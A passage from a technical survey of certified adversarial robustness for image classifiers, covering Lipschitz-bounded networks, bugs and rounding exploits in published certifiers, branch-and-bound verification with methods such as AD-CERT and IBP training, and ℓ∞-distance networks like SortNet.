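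If W is the first weight matrix, and A and B are a layer's weights on the cosines and the sines, the bound for the whole network is

K = ‖W‖ · ‖(A₁ B₁)‖ · … · ‖(A_L B_L)‖.

To keep the bound K below a chosen limit L*, training minimises the loss plus μ·K, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Every 200 steps, it multiplies μ by K/L*. With a limit of 20, a bound of 30 makes the penalty 1.5 times as strong, and a bound of 10 halves it. The method dates from 1972. Its one practical drawback is that the bound moves around the limit instead of staying below it. One of the ten final quadrature classifiers exceeded its limit by 0.23%, though its certificates would still be valid if computed with the actual value of K.

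### Tests on handwritten digits

Kuang and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons under ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100. They compared quadrature networks with networks built from four kinds of layer that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, and with ReLU networks trained under the same penalty. The table gives the training loss at five of the limits and omits AOL, which had the highest loss at every limit.

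| Limit | CPL | Sandwich | SLL | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

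Quadrature networks had the lowest loss at the seven loosest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. At the loosest limits, even the ReLU network with a penalty did better than Sandwich, whose layers satisfy LipSDP's condition by construction. At a limit of 10, the ReLU network's loss was six times the quadrature network's, so the activation matters most when the constraint is tight.

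The differences in loss barely affected classification, with test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit. The loss differences would probably matter little for certificates too. With one serious rival class, a very small loss corresponds to a margin of about −ln(loss). At a limit of 100, this gives margins of 18.6 for the quadrature network and 17.7 for Sandwich, and radii of about 0.13 for both. At a limit of 10, the radii are about 0.53 for quadrature and 0.57 for CPL.

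These rough figures are far below the usual MNIST radius of 1.58, which requires much tighter limits. GloRo's network for that radius had a bound of 2.3 on score differences, while a limit of 10 allows a bound of about 14. CPL already performed better at the tighter limits tested, so the experiment gives no reason to expect quadrature networks to outperform it at the limits robust classifiers need. The experiment also left out sorting networks because they took too long to train.

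The second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to d numbers and then reconstruct it. Each had to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. The table gives the average squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best linear method.

| Numbers kept, d | PCA | MaxMin | Quadrature | Quadrature's reduction from PCA |
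|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 33.37 | 12% |
| 16 | 27.29 | 27.29 | 22.66 | 17% |
| 32 | 17.24 | 17.24 | 13.28 | 23% |
| 64 | 9.29 | 9.28 | 7.03 | 24% |
| 128 | 4.29 | 4.27 | 3.38 | 21% |

All the other networks did about as well as PCA or worse. MaxMin, CPL and SLL could not avoid this, because they end with a linear map from d numbers to 784 pixels, so all their reconstructions lie in a flat d-dimensional set. PCA finds the best such set, so no training method can beat it by more than the small error of an approximate PCA calculation. The quadrature network first turns its d numbers into 2d cosines and sines, so its reconstructions can curve through up to 2d dimensions. Its lead therefore reflects a more flexible decoder and is weak evidence that its Lipschitz bound is tighter. Giving the other networks one more nonlinear layer after the bottleneck would make the comparison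 fairer.

Kuang and colleagues report no certified accuracy and no results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Penalising the product bound has been shown to work at that scale only in other networks, such as LiResNet.

### How a valid theorem produced false certificates

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make GloRo's published code certify predictions that are not robust.

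The first is a mistake in the power method. After each iteration, the code rescales its vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. If the layer's weights are very small, the true length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks with every iteration and the computed norm comes out too low.

An attacker can cause this on purpose, because a ReLU network's outputs don't change if one layer's weights are halved and the next layer's are doubled. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly rescaled the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network in this way. The network had 98.45% accuracy, and the code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58, while GloRo's best network reached 62.8%. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images from the 10,000-image test set. Someone could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness,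 and the standard tool would confirm the claim.

The second flaw is that the code mishandles tied scores. When it looks for the strongest rival to the predicted class, it identifies the predicted class by its score, so it excludes every class with that score. If all the scores are equal, no rival is left and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks by searching for images that give every class a score of zero.

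The third flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and range. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to 0, so the code certifies everything. This flaw affects any certifier that ignores rounding. The first two are ordinary bugs, which the group reported to the developers.

### Bounding a norm from above

Even a correct implementation of the power method approaches the norm from below, which is unsafe for certification. The norm of a matrix M is the largest value of ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v. The power method computes this ratio for only one vector, which it improves by repeatedly multiplying by MᵀM, so its estimate can't exceed the true norm.

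Gram iteration instead approaches the spectral norm from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value and makes the largest dominate the sum. After n steps, taking the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm undoes the squaring and gives the bound.

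For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, the true norm is 2. Starting the power method from the vector (1, 1) gives these estimates:

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

If the power method had started from (0, 1), it would have returned 1 at every step. A random start makes this unlikely, but the method can still converge slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while the power method had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The matrix entries also grow very quickly, so the program must rescale the matrix at every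 step and undo this exactly at the end.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a precise statement of what it should do. They required that if the program certifies a list of scores, then for any input that produces those scores, no change within the radius can alter the prediction. Dafny's tools verified the code itself, assuming a few standard facts about matrices.

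The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep them from growing too long, it cuts the entries off after 16 decimal places at each Gram step, bounds the resulting error and adds that bound back. It computes square roots with an ancient averaging method that approaches the answer from above. The table gives results for networks trained with GloRo's method. The fifth column shows how many points of certified accuracy the verified program lost compared with GloRo's own code.

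| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Loss | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 0.03 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 0.22 | 19 hours |

The losses are tiny, so a sound calculation need not weaken the certificates. The bounds are calculated once, on a laptop, and certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. The low CIFAR-10 accuracy comes mainly from the type of network. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and extending it to convolutions is left to future work.

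The proof still assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors grow as precision falls. The bfloat16 format, which LipNeXt uses to speed up training, represents numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of about 0.03. If a 1-Lipschitz network stored its scores in this format, rounding two of them could change their difference by 0.03, while certification at radius 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.20. Brau and colleagues note that with reduced precision, the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, including training.

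Attackers can exploit rounding errors even at ordinary precision. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched systematically for such errors and found adversarial examples inside certified radii, both for linear models with exact certificates and for a neural network checked by a prominent verifier. Some of these examples were within the radius even when measured exactly. As a defence, they propose replacing each computed number with an interval certain to contain the true value, and certifying only what holds for the whole interval.

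## Branch-and-bound verification of ReLU networks trained for it: AD-CERT on CIFAR-10

Interval arithmetic can cover an attacker's changes as well as rounding errors. If each input coordinate can move by up to ε, a verifier can compute limits for every neuron, layer by layer, and finally for the margin. If the margin's lower limit is positive, no such change can alter the prediction, and the proof needs no Lipschitz constant. Branch-and-bound verifiers start from limits like these and refine them when they are too loose. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a ReLU network for such a verifier with a method called AD-CERT. The network reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, which appears to be the highest deterministic result at that radius.

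### Bounding the margin directly

For an image x of class y, the verifier looks for the smallest value of

(score of y at x′) − (score of i at x′)

over all images x′ within ℓ∞ distance ε of x. If the minimum is positive for every rival class i, no change within the radius can alter the prediction.

A small two-class example shows how the calculation works. The classifier decides by the sign of

s(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

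The score is 0.2 for negative x, rises to 0.7 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, and stays there. It is never negative, so no input changes the class. But the slope just to the right of 0 is 1, so at x = 0 a Lipschitz certificate covers a radius of only 0.2.

Suppose x can take any value between −1 and 1. Interval bound propagation finds that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5. The lower limit on the score is therefore 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3, which does not prove that the score is positive. This limit is below the true minimum because it combines the smallest value of the first neuron, which requires x ≤ 0, with the largest value of the second, which requires x = 1.

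A linear relaxation keeps each neuron's relationship to x. If a neuron's input u lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit h, then for any α between 0 and 1,

αu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Together, the possible lower lines and the upper line enclose a triangle. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a proof for this larger region also holds for the network, because the region contains every output the real neuron can produce. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.25(x + 1), so

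s(x) ≥ 0.2 + αx − 0.25(x + 1) = −0.05 + (α − 0.25)x.

Setting α to 0.25 removes x and gives a lower limit of −0.05, which is much closer but still negative.

The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) is on or off. If it is off, it contributes nothing, and the score is at least 0.2. If it is on, it equals x − 0.5, so the score is 0.7 + ReLU(x) − x, which is at least 0.7. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

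The verifier α,β-CROWN applies these steps to whole networks. It adjusts a slope α for each uncertain neuron to raise the lower limit as far as possible. It also adds the split conditions to the bound, each weighted by a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case where x − 0.5 is at most 0, for example, β(x − 0.5) is never positive, so adding it to the score cannot raise the score. A lower limit on the sum is therefore also a lower limit on the score.

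If a case still has a negative limit, the verifier splits another neuron. It stops when every case has a positive limit, when it finds an adversarial example, or when time runs out. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake answered the same question in 2019 with a general mixed-integer solver, using binary variables for the neuron states, as LipMIP does.

### Robust networks that a verifier can't certify

Verifiers have improved, but ordinary training is still not enough to produce networks they can verify. Even adversarial training, which alters each training image to fool the network and then trains on the altered image, usually produces networks that are robust in practice but very hard to verify.

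Melis and colleagues started from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025). The network kept 72.41% accuracy at radius 2/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but none of the first ten test images could be certified within 1,000 seconds each. Mao and colleagues had reported the same result with MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier.

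A larger test on CIFAR-10 had a similar outcome to the ten-image test. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a third verifier on the first 500 test images for up to 600 seconds each. The verifier certified 1.2% of them for a network with 73.26% accuracy under attack. It certified none at radius 8/255.

On Tiny-ImageNet at radius 1/255, however, De Palma's adversarially trained network reached 17.4% certified accuracy, about half its accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues had found no certifiable images among their first ten on that dataset, but at a rate of 17.4%, a sample of ten would contain none about 15% of the time. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always prevent certification, though it leaves most of a network's robustness unproved.

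Verification gets harder as more neurons can switch. All these experiments use CNN7, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. Based on its layer sizes, the CIFAR-10 version has about 17.2 million weights and 230,000 ReLU neurons. If 100 of those neurons can switch near an image, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons switch by feeding 50 noisy copies of each image through the network. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained with interval bounds had a third as many switching neurons as an adversarially trained one.

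### Why loose intervals train better

Interval training, usually called IBP training after interval bound propagation, computes the loss from worst-case scores. If the inputs to a linear layer have centre c and half-width r, the outputs have

centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with all entries made positive. A ReLU layer simply applies ReLU to both limits. After the last layer, the loss uses the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible scores of its rivals. Training can reduce this loss by improving the predictions or by narrowing the intervals. Each step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

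Surprisingly, training with tighter linear relaxations usually gives worse networks than training with looser ones. Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that the losses from tighter relaxations are less smooth, can be discontinuous, and are highly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

The score s(x) shows how a jump can happen. Optimising α for every neuron at every training step takes a lot of computation, so a fast method might use a fixed rule instead. One such rule sets α to 1 if h is farther from zero than l, and to 0 otherwise. The input to ReLU(x) has limits of −1 and 1, exactly where this rule switches. A tiny change to the neuron's bias would move the lower limit on the score from −0.3 to −0.8, while the interval limits would hardly change. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which does not reflect such jumps.

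Training also makes interval bounds much tighter, just as GloRo's training tightens the product bound. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with IBP at radius 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 55.99% and its accuracy under attack was 56.10%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.11 points.

But the constraint that keeps the intervals narrow also reduces clean accuracy. The same architecture reaches 91.27% with ordinary training and only 67.49% with IBP. IBP training also produces less robustness than adversarial training, but the verifier can prove nearly all of it, whereas some of the robustness from adversarial training can't be proved.

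### Mixing an attack loss with an interval loss

The loss on an attacked image is never higher than the true worst-case loss, because a stronger attack might exist. The IBP loss is never lower, because the intervals include outputs that no real input produces. Newer methods combine the two:

- **SABR** runs an attack and then computes intervals only over a small box around the altered image. A larger box makes training more like IBP.
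- **TAPS** computes intervals for the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel. A version called STAPS also uses SABR's small box.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the losses, (1 − w)·L_attack + w·L_IBP.
- **CC-DIST** averages the attacked margins and their interval limits before computing the loss. It also trains the network to match the last hidden layer of a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

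AD-CERT also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but only through its class probabilities. Its loss is

L = (1 − w) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + w · L_IBP.

Here x is the original image, x_adv is the version altered to fool the student, and the P terms are class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The first term therefore trains the student to respond to the attacked image as the teacher responds to the original. The second term is the ordinary IBP loss, in which the teacher plays no part.

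Melis and colleagues prove that the first term gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The margin between two classes therefore has a finite target. If the teacher gives 90% to cat and 5% to dog, the target is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always reduces the loss further.

Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target might make the loss smoother and the network easier to certify, but the measured effect is small. In a comparison of training losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.85% of images. It certified 35.37% with a teacher that had not been trained against attacks, and CC-IBP, which is CC-DIST without a teacher, certified 34.80%.

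The best mixture depends strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, AD-CERT uses w = 0.01 at 2/255 and w = 0.5 at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, reducing w raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply because the verifier could no longer prove the extra robustness.

Mao and colleagues found that the best networks for small radii have intervals that are much too wide, so certification depends heavily on the later branch-and-bound search. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compiles earlier results for the original MTL-IBP networks. At 2/255, verification without splitting certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10, and branch-and-bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, branch-and-bound raised the certified share only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

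The mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Only the verifier's result after training counts as a certificate.

### Certified accuracy of AD-CERT and its rivals

The table gives clean and certified accuracy as Melis and colleagues list them. For TAPS, each entry is the better of the two versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
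|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

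AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every column, but it leads CC-DIST by less than half a point each time and has lower clean accuracy. The comparison also mixes three verifiers with different time limits. The first four rows come from CTBench and MN-BaB, the CC-DIST results from De Palma's verifier, and the AD-CERT results from α,β-CROWN.

Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same teacher and tested both with the same verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% and CC-DIST 59.80%, a gap of 5.4 points. But both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST had reached 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments. The settings and the teacher therefore probably explain most of the larger lead. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could help CC-DIST.

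Two results from other approaches are higher. The 1-Lipschitz network SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255, and randomized smoothing, whose guarantees are probabilistic, reaches 68.2% at 2/255.

### How much a perfect verifier could add

The difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy limits what a better verifier could add to AD-CERT's networks.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher: clean / under attack | AD-CERT: clean / under attack | AD-CERT: certified | Largest possible gain |
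|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 98.97% | 99.25% / 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 93.83% | 98.85% / 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 79.21% / 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 40.06% / 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

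α,β-CROWN has already proved nearly all the robustness these networks could have. More accuracy is lost in training than in verification. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's, and its accuracy under attack is 5.3 points lower.

A verifier that handled more uncertain neurons could still help indirectly, because training could then put less weight on the IBP loss and keep more of the teacher's accuracy. The table can't show how large that gain would be, because it covers only networks trained for today's verifiers.

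### Hours of proof for one test set

Melis and colleagues save time by using the fastest tests first. They discard misclassified images, run AutoAttack on the rest, and then try interval bounds and two kinds of linear relaxation. Only images that remain undecided go to branch-and-bound, for up to 400 seconds each, within a total limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives times on a slice of an A100 graphics processor, excluding the time to train the teacher.

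| Dataset and radius | Training | Certifying 10,000 images | Average per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes | 0.08 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 14.8 hours | 5.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 72.5 hours | 26 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 9.9 hours | 3.6 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 hours | 42.8 hours | 15 s |

Certifying CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about ten times as long as training the network. The 331 images that withstood the attack but remained uncertified probably took up much of the 72.5 hours of certification, about 37 hours if each used its full 400 seconds of branch-and-bound. GloRo's ℓ2 certificates for the same number of CIFAR-10 images took 0.4 seconds in total, though on a different processor.

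Kaulen and colleagues used much more computation because they compared many networks per method. They ran α,β-CROWN on H100 GPUs for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about ten in total, took 1,311 hours, or roughly 131 hours per network and 47 seconds per image. The SABR networks took 1,585 hours.

With a limit of 100 seconds, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, six to seven times less. Certified accuracies were slightly lower, but nearly all the same networks ranked best. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend developing training methods that make verification fast, instead of extending the time limit to certify a few more images.

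### How much of the progress comes from tuning

All these methods trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing a single network from each can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's best trade-offs, networks for which no other setting they tried raised one accuracy without lowering the other. They tested 300 settings for each method and radius, using fast verification during the search and α,β-CROWN at the end.

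Better tuning changed some of the rankings. MTL-IBP is an older method without a teacher, but on Tiny-ImageNet it reached 30.67% certified accuracy, 2.5 points above AD-CERT, with 39.75% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best MTL-IBP network certified 64.61%, half a point below AD-CERT. That difference is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which Kaulen and colleagues found to be as high as 0.5 points.

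Progress has largely stalled at the larger radius, 8/255. On CIFAR-10, well-tuned IBP, a training method from 2018, reached 35.35% certified accuracy, compared with 35.74% for the best MTL-IBP network and 35.84% for AD-CERT. AD-CERT has higher clean accuracy than that IBP network, 53.69% against 50.98%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius, because Lipschitz-based methods do better there.

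Mao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. They corrected errors in how published code handled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using statistics from the current batch, and tuned every method systematically. Almost every method improved, but the newer methods' lead over IBP shrank. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP's certified error had been about 8% higher than the best method's in relative terms, and this gap fell to 2.5%.

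Much of this tuning used the test images, so a setting can look good partly because it happens to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues followed this common practice in their main experiments to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. They found worse trade-offs for all four methods they tested at 2/255, and almost always worse ones at 8/255. They conclude that published results are substantially inflated. Holding out images may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop.

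### Larger images and ℓ2 changes

The largest dataset in these experiments is ImageNet64, which is ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels. At ℓ∞ radius 1/255, De Palma's CC-DIST networks averaged 28.62% clean accuracy, 18.35% accuracy under attack and 14.12% certified accuracy. The earlier CC-IBP method reached 13.56% certified accuracy. None of the four groups reports a result for full-size ImageNet images or for a network close in size to LipNeXt, which has billions of parameters.

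They also report no ℓ2 results. Mao and colleagues say they know of no scalable deterministic certified training method for norms other than ℓ∞. Their statement can only refer to IBP-style methods, because GloRo and LipNeXt both train for deterministic ℓ2 certificates. De Palma notes that Lipschitz methods are very effective in ℓ2.

In a rough comparison on CIFAR-10, made by converting between the norms, LipNeXt and AD-CERT each do better in the norm they were trained for. The largest LipNeXt has 55.8% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 108/255, which covers all ℓ∞ changes up to about 1.95/255. AD-CERT reaches 65.08% at almost the same ℓ∞ radius with a much smaller network and no generated images. However, its ℓ∞ certificates only cover ℓ2 changes far smaller than the usual ℓ2 radius.

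### Proofs about a network that isn't quite the one in use

Branch-and-bound verifiers, like Lipschitz certificates, are vulnerable to rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how to construct adversarial images that exploit the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic. An attacker who can also change the network's architecture or weights can use the method to make CROWN, the linear-relaxation verifier that α,β-CROWN builds on, give wrong results.

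Careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding a network's exact output and bounding the output that a particular computer produces. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries can add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can produce different scores on different machines.

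Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of these operations and change their behaviour in response. Such a network can pass verification and then misbehave in use. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They designed these networks to exploit the weakness, so the result doesn't show that rounding has distorted the certified accuracies of honestly trained networks such as AD-CERT's. The vulnerability matters most when someone verifies a network from an untrusted source.

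The 2020 paper recommends modelling the floating-point arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantised networks, which can avoid floating-point calculations altogether. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the deployed network takes significantly more computation than verifying the exact one. That would add to verification times that already run to days for a single test set.

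## SortNet: a tight-by-construction network for bounded changes to every pixel

SortNet certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 test images at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT, which has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255. SortNet needs no verifier because it is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, so certifying an image takes one run of the network and a division by two. The three papers that developed SortNet and the networks it builds on, from 2021 and 2022, all have Bohang Zhang of Peking University as first author.

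### Why orthogonal layers don't help

An orthogonal layer preserves Euclidean length, but it can increase the largest change to any coordinate. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns the change (0.1, 0.1) into (0, 0.141), so this rotation has an ℓ∞ norm of √2. The norm of an orthogonal matrix with d rows can reach √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Converting an ℓ2 certificate doesn't avoid the problem. To cover all ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 443/255, but the largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results is 108/255.

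A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if the absolute values in each row of its weight matrix add up to at most 1. Square matrices preserve the ℓ∞ length of every input only if they just reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, so they never combine different coordinates. A neuron that combines them has to compute something like a weighted average. If it averages d coordinates equally and only one of them changes, the output changes by 1/d as much.

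### What networks of averages can't certify

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved how damaging this averaging can be. Their theorem covers networks of any depth and width that meet two conditions:

1. In every weight matrix, the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1.
2. Every activation acts on one neuron at a time and is 1-Lipschitz.

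The inputs are lists of d zeros and ones, and the correct class depends only on the number of ones. One such rule is logical OR, which checks whether at least one coordinate is 1. Any two different lists are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so some 1-Lipschitz function certifies all of them at radius 1/2. According to the theorem, every such rule that uses both classes has a dataset on which no network of this type can certify every example at a radius above 1/(2d).

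For OR, the dataset consists of the list of all zeros and the d lists with a single 1. The proof adds up how much each neuron changes over d separate experiments, each of which starts from all zeros and switches on one coordinate:

1. In the first layer, switching on coordinate i changes a neuron by at most the absolute value of its weight on that coordinate. These values add up to at most 1, so the neuron's changes over all d experiments also add up to at most 1.
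2. A neuron in the next layer combines such neurons with weights that again add up to at most 1. Its total change is therefore at most 1 too, and the same holds in every later layer.
3. The two class scores together change by at most 2 over all d experiments, so in at least one experiment they change by at most 2/d.
4. That experiment must change the predicted class. The margins before and after the switch then add up to at most 2/d, so one of them is at most 1/d. The certified radius is half the margin, or 1/(2d).

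With three coordinates, the limit is 1/6. A network can reach it by using the average of the coordinates as the score for "at least one" and 1/3 minus the average as the score for "none". The margin is then 1/3 on all four lists.

The theorem also holds for the activation |x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1, so the flattening that limits ReLU in ℓ2 networks is not the cause here. Zhang and colleagues blame the restricted linear layers instead. They also show that when such networks approximate the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, their worst error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). For large d, this is little better than always answering 1/2, which gives a worst error of 1/2.

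The theorem limits only the certificate, because scaling down an ordinary ReLU network to meet both conditions shrinks its margins without changing any prediction. A branch-and-bound verifier doesn't rely on these margins, so the theorem doesn't restrict it. Zhang and colleagues also expect that more careful Lipschitz bounds could avoid this limit, though certification would be slower.

The theorem doesn't apply to sorting activations, because they act on several neurons at once. But MaxMin compares only two values at a time, so finding the largest of d values takes many layers. For 784 inputs, the size of an MNIST image, a four-layer MaxMin network has a worst-case error of at least 0.49. Earlier experiments used no more than four layers, and a GroupSort network certified only 2.0% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, despite 97.0% clean accuracy. Insufficient depth is one possible reason, but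 in 2021 Zhang's group suspected the slow projection step that keeps GroupSort's weight matrices within their limits.

### A neuron that measures distance

The group's own design replaces the weighted sum. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, introduced a neuron that stores a vector w and a bias b and computes

u(x) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

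The output is small only if the input is close to the stored vector in every coordinate.

If no input coordinate changes by more than r, then no difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by more than r, and neither does the largest difference. Every neuron in a layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and so is the whole network. This guarantee holds without constraining or rescaling any weights.

If w and b are zero and the inputs aren't negative, the neuron computes the largest coordinate. We can then solve the OR problem by using the largest coordinate as the score for "at least one" and 1 minus it as the score for "none". For any d, this gives a margin of 1 and a certified radius of 1/2, which is the best possible radius.

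*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that two layers of these neurons can certify a whole training set at radius r if images of different classes are always more than 2r apart. The network memorises the data, as in the similar proof by Huster and colleagues. Its first layer stores every training image, and its second finds the nearest one in each class. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255.

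### Adding the smaller differences

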